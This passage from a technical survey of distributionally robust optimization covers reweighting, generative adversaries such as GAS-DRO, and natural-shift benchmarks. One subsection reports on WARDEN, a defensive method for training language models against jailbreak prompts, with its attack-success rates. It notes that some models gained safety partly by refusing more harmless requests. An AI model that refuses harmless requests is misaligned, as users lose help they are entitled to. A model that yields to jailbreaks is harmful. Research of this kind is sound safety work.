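When group labels aren't available, generating extra data now works better than the earlier methods. *SAGE* (2026) creates new images for underrepresented cases, and it beat the best comparable method in worst-group accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift, another image benchmark.

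Another version of the game uses unlabelled data from the new setting. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fix the distribution of inputs to the one observed there and allow the adversary only to mix the relations between input and label found in the training sources. This removes shifts that the new data already rule out. In a simulation with two sources, the resulting classifier had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and ERM, although that is the loss the method minimises.

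### Reweighting in the safety training of language models

In 2026 the KL adversary also appeared in work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Developers can train against them by altering the vectors that represent a harmful request inside the model, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, and then teaching the model to refuse anyway. That is a moving adversary, and the standard methods average its loss over all requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, added a reweighting adversary on top. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

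$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the KL budget and $\kappa$ is a small extra penalty for numerical stability. The sum $\lambda+\kappa$ plays the part of $\tau$, so a lower $\lambda$ concentrates training on the requests where the model is most vulnerable. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model or recomputes the best value at every step.

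Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The table shows some of the results for three established training methods, CAPO, CAT and MixAT. Attack success is the average over the four tests, and the last two columns give the percentage of harmless requests that the model still answered properly.

| Model, base method and $\lambda$ | Attack success, base | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless, base | Harmless, WARDEN |
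|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO, recomputed | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO, recomputed | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, recomputed | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, learned | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT, learned | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

The clearest improvement was on Mistral-7B, where attack success more than halved with almost no downside. Zephyr-7B and one of the Llama-3 versions became safer partly by refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones, so attack success alone would overstate the benefit. Where the base method was already strong, the changes were small. Each test used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so a single request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

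WARDEN needed to adjust the strength of its reweighting, controlled by $\lambda$, during training. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success was 20.6% when WARDEN recomputed $\lambda$ at each step and 36.9% when it learned $\lambda$ from a starting value of 5. Fixing $\lambda$ at 5 gave 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% of CAPO without reweighting. A budget of about 0.1 worked best, and larger budgets raised attack success, probably because a few very hard requests dominated the training.

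WARDEN can only emphasise attacks that the underlying method already generates, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee against substantially different ones. The four models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left larger models and broader sets of attacks to future work.

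## Planted shifts: adversaries that generate new inputs

A reweighting adversary cannot produce kinds of input missing from the training data, such as night-time pictures when every training picture shows a street by day. An adversary that generates inputs can, but it needs another rule to keep them realistic, and their labels have to stay correct. Researchers have built these adversaries using gradient ascent on stored examples, learned transformations such as turning sunshine into snow, and generative models, which learn to produce new samples resembling their training data.

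### Fictitious domains added to the training set

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, adapted the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues to larger changes in images. Their adversary measures distance between the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer, called features, instead of between pixels. Colouring a grey digit changes almost every pixel but should change the features much less. With $g(x)$ for the features of picture $x$, the adversary maximises

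$$\ell(\theta; x, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,|g(x)-g(x_0)|^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting picture and $\gamma$ is the price of movement. Changing a label has an infinite cost, so the new picture keeps the label of $x_0$. Training then goes as follows.

1. Train the classifier for a fixed number of steps (100 in the digit experiments).
2. Copy a sample of pictures and move each copy by gradient ascent on the objective above (15 steps).
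3. Add the altered copies to the training set for good, with their original labels.
4. Repeat this $K$ times, then finish training on the enlarged set.

The adversary therefore runs only $K$ times, instead of once per batch as in the standard loop. Later rounds can start from pictures altered in earlier rounds, and the penalty applies only to movement within a round, so a picture can move further from the original each round.

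Volpi and colleagues trained a small image network on 10,000 pictures from MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and tested it on four other digit collections. The table gives accuracy with $\gamma = 1$.

| Test set | ERM | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
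| SYN (computer-made digits) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS (digits from American post) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Four rounds added 3.5 to 5 percentage points of accuracy on the three distant datasets, where accuracy varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. Accuracy fell on USPS. Volpi and colleagues explained that USPS is very similar to MNIST, so an adversary searching for the worst case never explores inputs like those in USPS.

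The penalty weight $\gamma$ made little difference. With four rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as $\gamma$ ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$. The number of ascent steps and rounds probably limited the adversary more than the penalty did.

A second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated street scenes. The task was to assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. The score measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, with 100 as a perfect match. Each network was trained on 900 images of one place in one condition, then tested on other places in five conditions (dawn, fog, night, spring and winter).

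Networks trained on highway scenes did better with the adversary than with ERM in all 50 tests. After training on highways at night, for example, the average score in a New York-like city rose from 11.7 to 20.5. But a network trained on the city in spring did worse than ERM in nine of its ten tests, and its average score on highways fell from 15.8 to 13.5. The adversary therefore helped most when the training images were unusual, such as night scenes, and could lower scores when they were not.

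### Searching the settings of a learned transformation

Gradient ascent on pixels has no information about what snow looks like. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, gave the adversary a function $G(x,\delta)$ that turns picture $x$ into a new version, with $\delta$ setting the kind and amount of change. The classifier then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(\theta;\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

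The adversary can choose only $\delta$, from a fixed set $\Delta$, so it can make only pictures that $G$ can produce. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$. Sometimes $G$ is known in advance, as with rotation, where $\delta$ is an angle.

No formula turns a sunny scene into a snowy one, so Robey and colleagues learned the transformation from two sets of unlabelled pictures, one sunny and one snowy. The sets need not show the same places. An existing image-translation method called MUNIT learns to split a picture into its content and a short code for conditions such as weather. Changing the code and rebuilding the picture gives the same scene with a dusting of snow or a blizzard. The code had eight numbers, each between 0 and 1, so the adversary searched over these numbers instead of all the pixel values.

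Robey and colleagues trained classifiers in three ways. Model-based adversarial training takes gradient steps on $\delta$ to increase the loss, and moves $\delta$ back into the cube if it leaves. Model-based robust training draws $k$ random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss. Model-based data augmentation uses random settings without searching for the worst. The first two methods also include the loss on the original pictures in the classifier's update, to keep it accurate on them.

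The random search is weaker than its description suggests, because its pseudocode compares the total loss over a whole batch. Suppose one draw gives two pictures losses of 3 and 0, and another gives them losses of 1 and 1. The method keeps the first draw, for a total of 3, although choosing the worse draw for each picture would give 4.

Robey and colleagues reported higher accuracy across twelve datasets than ERM, ordinary adversarial training and data augmentation. The largest gain was 30 percentage points, on parts of ImageNet-C, which applies artificial snow, fog, contrast changes and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. They also combined transformations to handle two shifts at once, and reused a transformation learned on one dataset to train classifiers for another.

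The method needs examples of the shift, but not their labels, to learn $G$. Volpi and colleagues used no data from the test domains, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Robey's later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), relaxes the requirement by learning transformations from the differences between several training domains, for instance in medical and satellite images.

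### Making the generative model the adversary

A generative model can also take the adversary's place entirely. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a network to move the whole training distribution to a worse one. If $T(x)$ is the place to which the network moves $x$, the network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(T(x)) - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,|T(x)-x|^2\Big].$$

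Here a larger $\gamma$ lowers the penalty on movement. The objective is the same as for the maps built from convex networks, but this map is a flow, a chain of small reversible steps that Xu and colleagues trained block by block.

A trained map is useful because the exact worst case sits on a limited number of points. A robust detector built from that solution is defined only at those points, so it gives no answer for a new input. The exact calculation also becomes very large, because the number of variables grows with the square of the number of examples. The 5,000 or so MNIST pictures of one digit require about 25 million variables. A trained map applies to new inputs immediately, and it can also keep the relationships within an example, such as those between neighbouring hours of demand. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) recommends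 such maps to planners who need adverse but plausible scenarios.

In a flow, the only thing that holds the adversary near the data is the penalty on distance. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, used a different limit. Their adversary is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data in small steps and can then turn pure noise into new samples. Its training loss $J$ measures how badly it predicts the noise in real examples. With $\phi$ for the generator's parameters and $P_\phi$ for the distribution of its samples, the game is

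$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\phi}\big[\ell(\theta;x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\phi)\le\epsilon.$$

The generator may change in any way that raises the classifier's loss, as long as it still models the real data well. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extended the method to other generators and called it GAS-DRO.

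The limit on $J$ also limits $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)$, up to terms that do not depend on $\phi$. The usual KL adversary limits $\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi\,\|\,P)$, which is infinite if the generator produces anything with zero probability in training. The reversed form averages over real data only, so it can stay finite in that case. For example, if 90% of a generator's samples follow the training distribution and 10% are of a kind that never occurs there, the reversed divergence is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

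That number is the same whether the 10% are plausible night scenes or meaningless noise, since the reversed divergence depends only on how well the generator covers the real data. So the theorem limits how much of the adversary's output can be new, but not how strange the new part is. Wen and Yang rely on the generator to keep its samples realistic, because a network trained on real data tends to produce variations on that data.

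### How the diffusion adversary learns

Training the generator against the classifier is harder than changing one image, because the generator takes hundreds of random steps to produce each sample. Wen and Yang used a method from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. The generator's reward for each sample is the classifier's loss on it.

1. Train a diffusion model on the original data.
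2. Generate samples and compute the classifier's loss on each.
3. Adjust the generator to make high-loss samples more likely, while charging a price $\mu$ per unit of $J$.
4. Raise $\mu$ if $J$ is above the budget $\epsilon$, and lower it otherwise. Repeat from step 2 for several rounds.
5. Generate a new dataset, update the classifier on it, and return to step 2.

In the simplest version of step 3, a sample with a loss of 2 gets four times the weight in the generator's update as a sample with a loss of 0.5. Wen and Yang used a more stable version that stops rewarding a sample once it is 1.4 times as likely as under a reference model. To save time, they adjusted only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps. The early steps of a diffusion model mostly determine a sample's overall form and the last ones its detail, so this shortcut probably narrows the range of shifts the adversary can find.

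They proved that the adversary's average shortfall from the worst case in the set shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. The classifier then approaches a stationary point, with an error that depends on that shortfall and on the number of samples.

### Forecasting carbon emissions

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity, the emissions per unit of power. The training data were 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets came from California in earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and Britain in 2021 to 2024. The experiment included both these natural shifts and planted ones.

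The table gives the mean squared error over the 14 test sets, the error on the worst of them, and the resources used to train on one graphics card. P-DRO is the generative adversary of Michel and colleagues, here with the same diffusion design as GAS-DRO. DRAGEN, a method from 2022, uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. DRAGEN's adversary moves the codes within a Wasserstein budget.

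| Method | Average error | Worst error | Training time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 s | 0.03 GB |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 s | 0.4 GB |
| KL reweighting | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 s | 0.4 GB |
| Diffusion-generated data, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 s | 0.4 GB |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 s | 11.6 GB |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 s | 0.4 GB |
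| GAS-DRO, diffusion | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 s | 12.2 GB |
| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 s | 5.8 GB |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set, but much of its gain came from the generator alone. Adding ordinary diffusion samples to the training data, with no adversary, achieved about 62% of GAS-DRO's reduction in average error. The adversary contributed more on the worst test set, where ordinary samples reduced the error by only 12% and GAS-DRO by 46%. The 130 seconds for adding ordinary samples seem to leave out the training of the generator.

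The comparison with P-DRO is the closest test of whether new inputs help. Both methods use the same diffusion design, but P-DRO uses the usual KL framework, and its average error was 59% higher. The two methods also train the generator differently, so generating inputs outside the training data may not explain the whole gap.

The VAE version had almost the same average error as the diffusion version and the lowest worst-case error, and it trained in about a quarter of the time. Every method uses the same forecasting network after training, so the extra training time does not slow down forecasting.

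The 2025 paper's errors for this method match those of 2026 to the fourth decimal place, so the two papers report the same experiment. The fuller 2026 results contradict Wen and Yang's 2025 remark that all methods did better on test sets with smaller Wasserstein shifts. Queensland in 2021 is the furthest from the training data, at a distance of 0.305, but GAS-DRO's error was lower there (0.0186) than on Queensland in 2023 (0.0509), which is at a distance of 0.203. As in the earlier linear examples, the size of a shift does not reliably predict how much harm it does.

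Wen and Yang planted shifts by corrupting the test sequences in three ways. They added independent Gaussian noise, added Perlin noise (a smooth, cloud-like pattern), or replaced 30% of each sequence with a constant. The table gives average errors.

| Corruption | ERM | Wasserstein DRO | DRAGEN | GAS-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0450 | 0.0342 | 0.0230 | 0.0163 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0547 | 0.0438 | 0.0338 | 0.0282 |
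| Perlin noise | 0.0727 | 0.0657 | 0.0245 | 0.0171 |
| Replaced section | 0.0782 | 0.0699 | 0.0278 | 0.0174 |

GAS-DRO's error barely changed under the smooth noise and the replaced sections, although neither appeared in the training data. The Wasserstein adversary gave little protection against either. It had moved each sequence a short distance, and these corruptions change long stretches of a sequence at once.

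### From one set of handwritten digits to another

Wen and Yang also trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, where the method of Volpi and colleagues had lost accuracy. They used 4,096 training images, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and a network with only eight hidden units. GAS-DRO used a VAE in this experiment. The table gives accuracy on the original images and on images with a blocked-out area.

| Test set | ERM | KL reweighting | Wasserstein DRO | DRAGEN | GAS-DRO |
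|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.6% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| MNIST, 30% blocked | 59.3% | 59.6% | 62.9% | 65.2% | 62.1% |
| USPS | 60.2% | 63.9% | 65.5% | 64.1% | 71.8% |
| USPS, 5% blocked | 42.4% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 46.8% | 50.6% |

GAS-DRO gained 11.6 percentage points over ERM on USPS with almost no drop in accuracy on MNIST. Its 71.8% accuracy on USPS is still 7 points below that of the ERM network of Volpi and colleagues, which was larger and trained on more and sharper images. The two experiments also used different preprocessing for the USPS images. The gain is therefore clear for a very small classifier, but it is little evidence that GAS-DRO would help a network that already handles the shift fairly well.

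### When the label no longer fits

A generated picture can be realistic and still have the wrong label. Suppose the adversary starts from a "1". A slight distortion lowers the classifier's probability for "1" to 0.3, which gives a loss of about 1.2. Adding a stroke turns the digit into a "7" and lowers the probability to 0.01, which gives a loss of about 4.6. The adversary therefore chooses the "7", still labelled "1", unless the penalty for the stroke is at least 3.4 higher than the penalty for the distortion. Training on such pictures teaches the classifier to label a "7" as a "1". Reweighting adversaries also favour mislabelled examples because their loss is high, but a generating adversary can create new ones.

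In the method of Volpi and colleagues, the infinite cost of changing a label only stops the adversary from editing the label itself. It doesn't ensure that the picture still shows the same thing. Their theory in fact implies that the adversary heads towards other classes. For small moves, and if some picture exists for every set of features, the features shift by

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_j p_j w_j - w_y\Big),$$

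where $w_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$, $p_j$ is the probability the classifier gives that class, and $y$ is the correct class. With weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a probability of 0.8 for the correct first class and $\gamma=10$, the shift is $(-0.02, 0.02)$. It reduces the evidence for the correct class and adds evidence for the wrong one. Only the short distance protects the label.

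Robey and colleagues rely on the learned transformation to preserve an image's content. Their general training objective requires only that the distribution of transformed sunny pictures match that of snowy ones. A transformation that swapped two kinds of traffic sign while adding snow could meet that requirement if both kinds were equally common. MUNIT's separate code for content makes such a swap less likely, but MUNIT is trained without labels, so its training doesn't check that the class stays the same.

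Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Moderately Distributional Exploration for Domain Generalization*, made the assumption about labels explicit. They suppose that a picture comes from a semantic factor, such as the kind of animal, and a non-semantic factor, such as the style of drawing, and that only the semantic factor determines the label. Their adversary, called MODE, searches only the non-semantic factor:

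$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s}\,\ell\big(\theta;\,G(s,c),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the semantic part of a training picture and $s$ ranges over the permitted non-semantic parts. They argue that without this restriction an uncertainty set large enough to include the target also includes domains with different meanings, and the classifier then learns to be unsure about everything. Dai and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with the best methods of the time.

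Their guarantee requires the non-semantic factor to be independent of the semantic one in each training domain. Waterbirds violates this condition because its backgrounds depend on the bird. The theorem therefore doesn't cover shifts in a spurious feature, even though a search over backgrounds would be useful for them.

Forecasting avoids the problem of a fixed label, because the generator produces the past values and the value to predict together. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, used this approach to forecast the workload of a service that runs large language models, so that its operator can reserve enough computing power. The loss measures how bad the resulting decision is, and is usually higher when the forecast is too low. They reported better average and worst-case decisions than earlier DRO methods. Such a generator can change the relation between past and future, so the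 shifts it produces can include concept shifts. It can also produce relations that never occur in reality, and only the limit on its training loss constrains it.

### Shifts outside the generator's range

A generator can search only the distributions it can produce. Wen and Yang describe this limit with a number $\Gamma$, defined so that for every distribution that might occur in use, some setting of the generator's parameters produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of it. Their bound on the adversary's shortfall grows by $L_x\Gamma$, where $L_x$ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the input. With $L_x = 5$ and $\Gamma = 0.2$, for example, the adversary could underestimate the true worst loss by an extra 1.0. Even when suitable parameters exist, training still has to find them, starting from data that may contain no trace of the shift.

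In the forecasting experiment, halving the width of the diffusion network raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the worst from 0.0509 to 0.0608. The less flexible generator gave less protection, mostly where the forecasts were already poor. The average error was lowest with a budget of about 0.015, the value Wen and Yang used. With a smaller budget, the generator stayed too close to the training data, and with a larger one it produced irrelevant conditions for the forecaster to train on.

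GAS-DRO was less accurate than DRAGEN and Wasserstein DRO on the blocked-out MNIST digits, perhaps because its generator could not produce that shift. A VAE trained on whole digits is unlikely to generate one with a missing block. But DRAGEN used the same VAE design, so this cannot be the only reason.

GAS-DRO's error was 77% lower than ERM's on California's 2021 data but only 46% lower on Queensland's 2023 data, where it was still about ten times GAS-DRO's error on California's 2022 data. The generator was trained only on data from California. Either it could not produce sequences like Queensland's, or it could and the adversary chose others. The test errors alone are not enough to tell which.

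## Benchmarks of natural shift

A natural shift comes from a change such as a new camera, a later year or another state. Nobody knows in advance whether the adversary's uncertainty set contains it, whereas experimenters can check this for a shift they create themselves. Benchmarks of natural shift test many models on data from one source and then on data that other people collected elsewhere. Adversarial training and DRO have much weaker results on these benchmarks than on shifts that experimenters create.

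### New photographs of the same objects

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with a feature meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on far more data than usual. Most conditions used altered versions of existing images, but seven used unaltered images. For example, ImageNetV2 is a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of household scenes.

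Accuracy on the new pictures is a poor measure of robustness by itself. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the new pictures, but only because it started so far ahead. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with what its original accuracy would predict. They defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

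where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the original test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ gives the new accuracy that an ordinary model with the same original accuracy would have. To find $\beta$, they converted every accuracy $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and fitted a straight line through the ordinary models. On ImageNetV2 the line fitted almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$).

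A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice, so they also measured relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that an intervention causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary network scores 75% on the old pictures and 63% on the new ones, and that after adversarial training it scores 68% and 58%. If ordinary networks with 68% on the old pictures usually get 55% on the new ones, the effective robustness is +3 points. The relative robustness is −5 points, so the original network is the better choice for labeling the new pictures.

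On the newly collected datasets, almost none of the interventions gave effective robustness. Training on more data was the main exception, but its benefit was small and inconsistent. One network trained on 11,000 classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images had −0.2. The best model in the study reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks, which limit the size of the change to each picture.

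Adversarially trained networks did better when the natural shift resembled the changes they had trained on. Two tests scored each classifier on its worst frame in a short run of nearly identical video frames. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other. But for networks of the common ResNet-50 design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary networks were still more accurate on the worst frames. Adversarial training succeeded more clearly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

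Another test set, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but among stronger networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The photographs were therefore hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker networks. An adversary that trains against one classifier may have the same problem, because the worst cases it finds may not remain the worst when the classifier improves.

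The study included no DRO models, because Taori and colleagues knew of none already trained on ImageNet. Its negative result therefore applies only to adversaries that alter each picture slightly. Its models are more than six years old, but the newer comparison of adversaries on CIFAR-10 is consistent with that result.

### Why small perturbations can increase reliance on the background

Adversarial training can also make a classifier depend more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed this first for linear regression. In their model, the outcome depends only on a set of core features, and spurious features correlate with the core ones in training. If the adversary may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case squared error is

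$$c_2\,\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma + \varepsilon\,\|w\|\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary squared error, $w$ contains the model's weights, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The way to measure the size $\|w\|$ depends on how the adversary's limit works. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. If the adversary may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), it is the sum of the absolute weights.

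In an example with two features, the core feature equals the outcome and has a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature follows the outcome almost as closely in training, but its scale can differ. Ordinary training relies on the core feature, which is slightly more accurate. Each row of the table describes a model that predicts almost perfectly in training, and the last two columns show how far the adversary can push its prediction.

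| Weights (core, spurious) | Scale of spurious feature | Euclidean limit | Limit per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | any | $1.00\,\varepsilon$ | $1.00\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | $0.71\,\varepsilon$ | $1.00\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0, 0.33 | 3 | $0.33\,\varepsilon$ | $0.33\,\varepsilon$ |

Under a Euclidean limit, an adversary must divide its change between the features if the model uses both, so robust training favours using both. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the adversary can change both by the full amount, and using both brings no benefit when their scales are equal. If the spurious feature is three times as large, a model needs only a third of the weight on it, so a change of $\varepsilon$ in that feature shifts the output by only a third as much. Robust training then favours the spurious feature under either limit.

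Relying on the spurious feature increases error when its correlation with the outcome breaks. If the feature keeps its spread but becomes independent of the outcome, the mixture has a squared error of about 0.5, and the model that uses only the spurious feature has an error of about 2. A model that always predicts the average has an error of 1.

Moayeri and colleagues then compared twenty adversarially trained image networks with ordinary ones on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds and ObjectNet. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds, and the effect was larger when training used Euclidean limits on the perturbations than when it used per-pixel limits, as the theory predicts. Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious correlations can raise accuracy under attack if they persist in the test data. High accuracy under attack can therefore come partly from features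 that fail after a natural shift.

### When the same perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identified conditions in which training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations makes a classifier less dependent on a spurious feature. Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the classifier and the perturbations keep changing together, so they studied a two-stage version. They trained a classifier on clean data, perturbed the data once against it, and trained a new classifier on the perturbed data.

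Their data have two classes and two normally distributed features. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees with it in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. The separability of a feature, $m_1$ for the core one and $m_2$ for the spurious one, measures how far apart its two clusters lie relative to their spread. If $\tau$ is the relative weight that the classifier gives to the spurious feature, its accuracy on examples where the two features conflict is

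$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $m_1 = m_2 = 4$, lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises accuracy on the conflicting examples from 81% to 94%. Accuracy on the other examples falls only from 99.6% to 99.1%. What matters is therefore whether the perturbations raise or lower $\tau$.

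This rough calculation uses averages. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the distances of the core and spurious clusters from zero. The perturbation moves both features by $\varepsilon$ away from the correct label, so the core feature's average signal falls from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_1 - \varepsilon$. The spurious feature's average signal starts at only $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$, because the feature points the wrong way in some examples, and falls by the same $\varepsilon$. The table shows how much of each signal is lost when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

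| $\zeta$ | $\mu_1$ (core) | $\mu_2$ (spurious) | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 19% |

With a moderate correlation, the perturbation removes much more of the spurious signal than of the core signal, so the new classifier depends more on the core feature. With a strong correlation, this happens only if the core feature is easier to learn. If the spurious feature is easier, the perturbation mostly destroys the core signal. Wang and colleagues derived the same conditions for accuracy. The last row also matches Moayeri and colleagues' warning about spurious features on a larger scale.

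Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on simulated data, including with standard adversarial training, but did not test photographs or natural shifts. The result can explain why adversarial training helps on some datasets and hurts on others. To predict which will happen, a designer needs to know how strong the spurious correlation is and which feature the network learns more easily. Waterbirds is probably unfavourable for adversarial training, since its backgrounds match the birds in most pictures and networks learn backgrounds easily.

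### Tables, where the right answer often changes

A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so its correct label seldom changes, but a row in a table often omits information that affects the label. Two people with the same age, job and education can have different incomes because they live in different economies, so a model given only those columns faces a concept shift when it is applied to a different economy.

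Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how common concept shift is in American census data and traffic records. They trained models in one place and tested them in another. Accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places, and concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of these pairs.

To separate the causes, they compared the two places on the inputs that occur in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of input $x$ in the old and new places, the shared population has a density proportional to $\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$, which is zero for any input found in only one place. The part of the drop that they attribute to concept shift is

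$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell \mid x]\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid x]\big],$$

the change in loss when the labels come from the new place $Q$ instead of the old place $P$ while the inputs still follow the shared population $S$. The rest of the drop comes from the change in inputs.

The table shows some of their results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the old setting predicts its accuracy in the new one, across 22 methods with 200 configurations each.

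| Task and change | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

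Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves, as an example in which only the inputs change. Accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the shifted data fairly well in the two cases with little concept shift and poorly in the others. Effective robustness is therefore hard to define for such data, because it requires a reliable line relating the two accuracies across ordinary models.

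Another tabular benchmark seems to disagree. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 tasks in areas such as finance, health care and education. It found a linear trend between accuracy before and after the shift, and a strong relationship between the size of the drop and the change in class proportions. A linear trend across tasks can arise simply because some tasks are much easier than others, so the two results may be compatible. It also reports that robust methods narrowed the gap in accuracy between old and new data but lowered accuracy on the old data.

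In Puerto Rico, the model trained in California did worst on certain college-educated people who worked full time in occupations such as management, law and education. Those jobs depend on language, and Puerto Rico's main language is Spanish. When Liu and colleagues gave the model a column about English ability, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and accuracy in California hardly changed.

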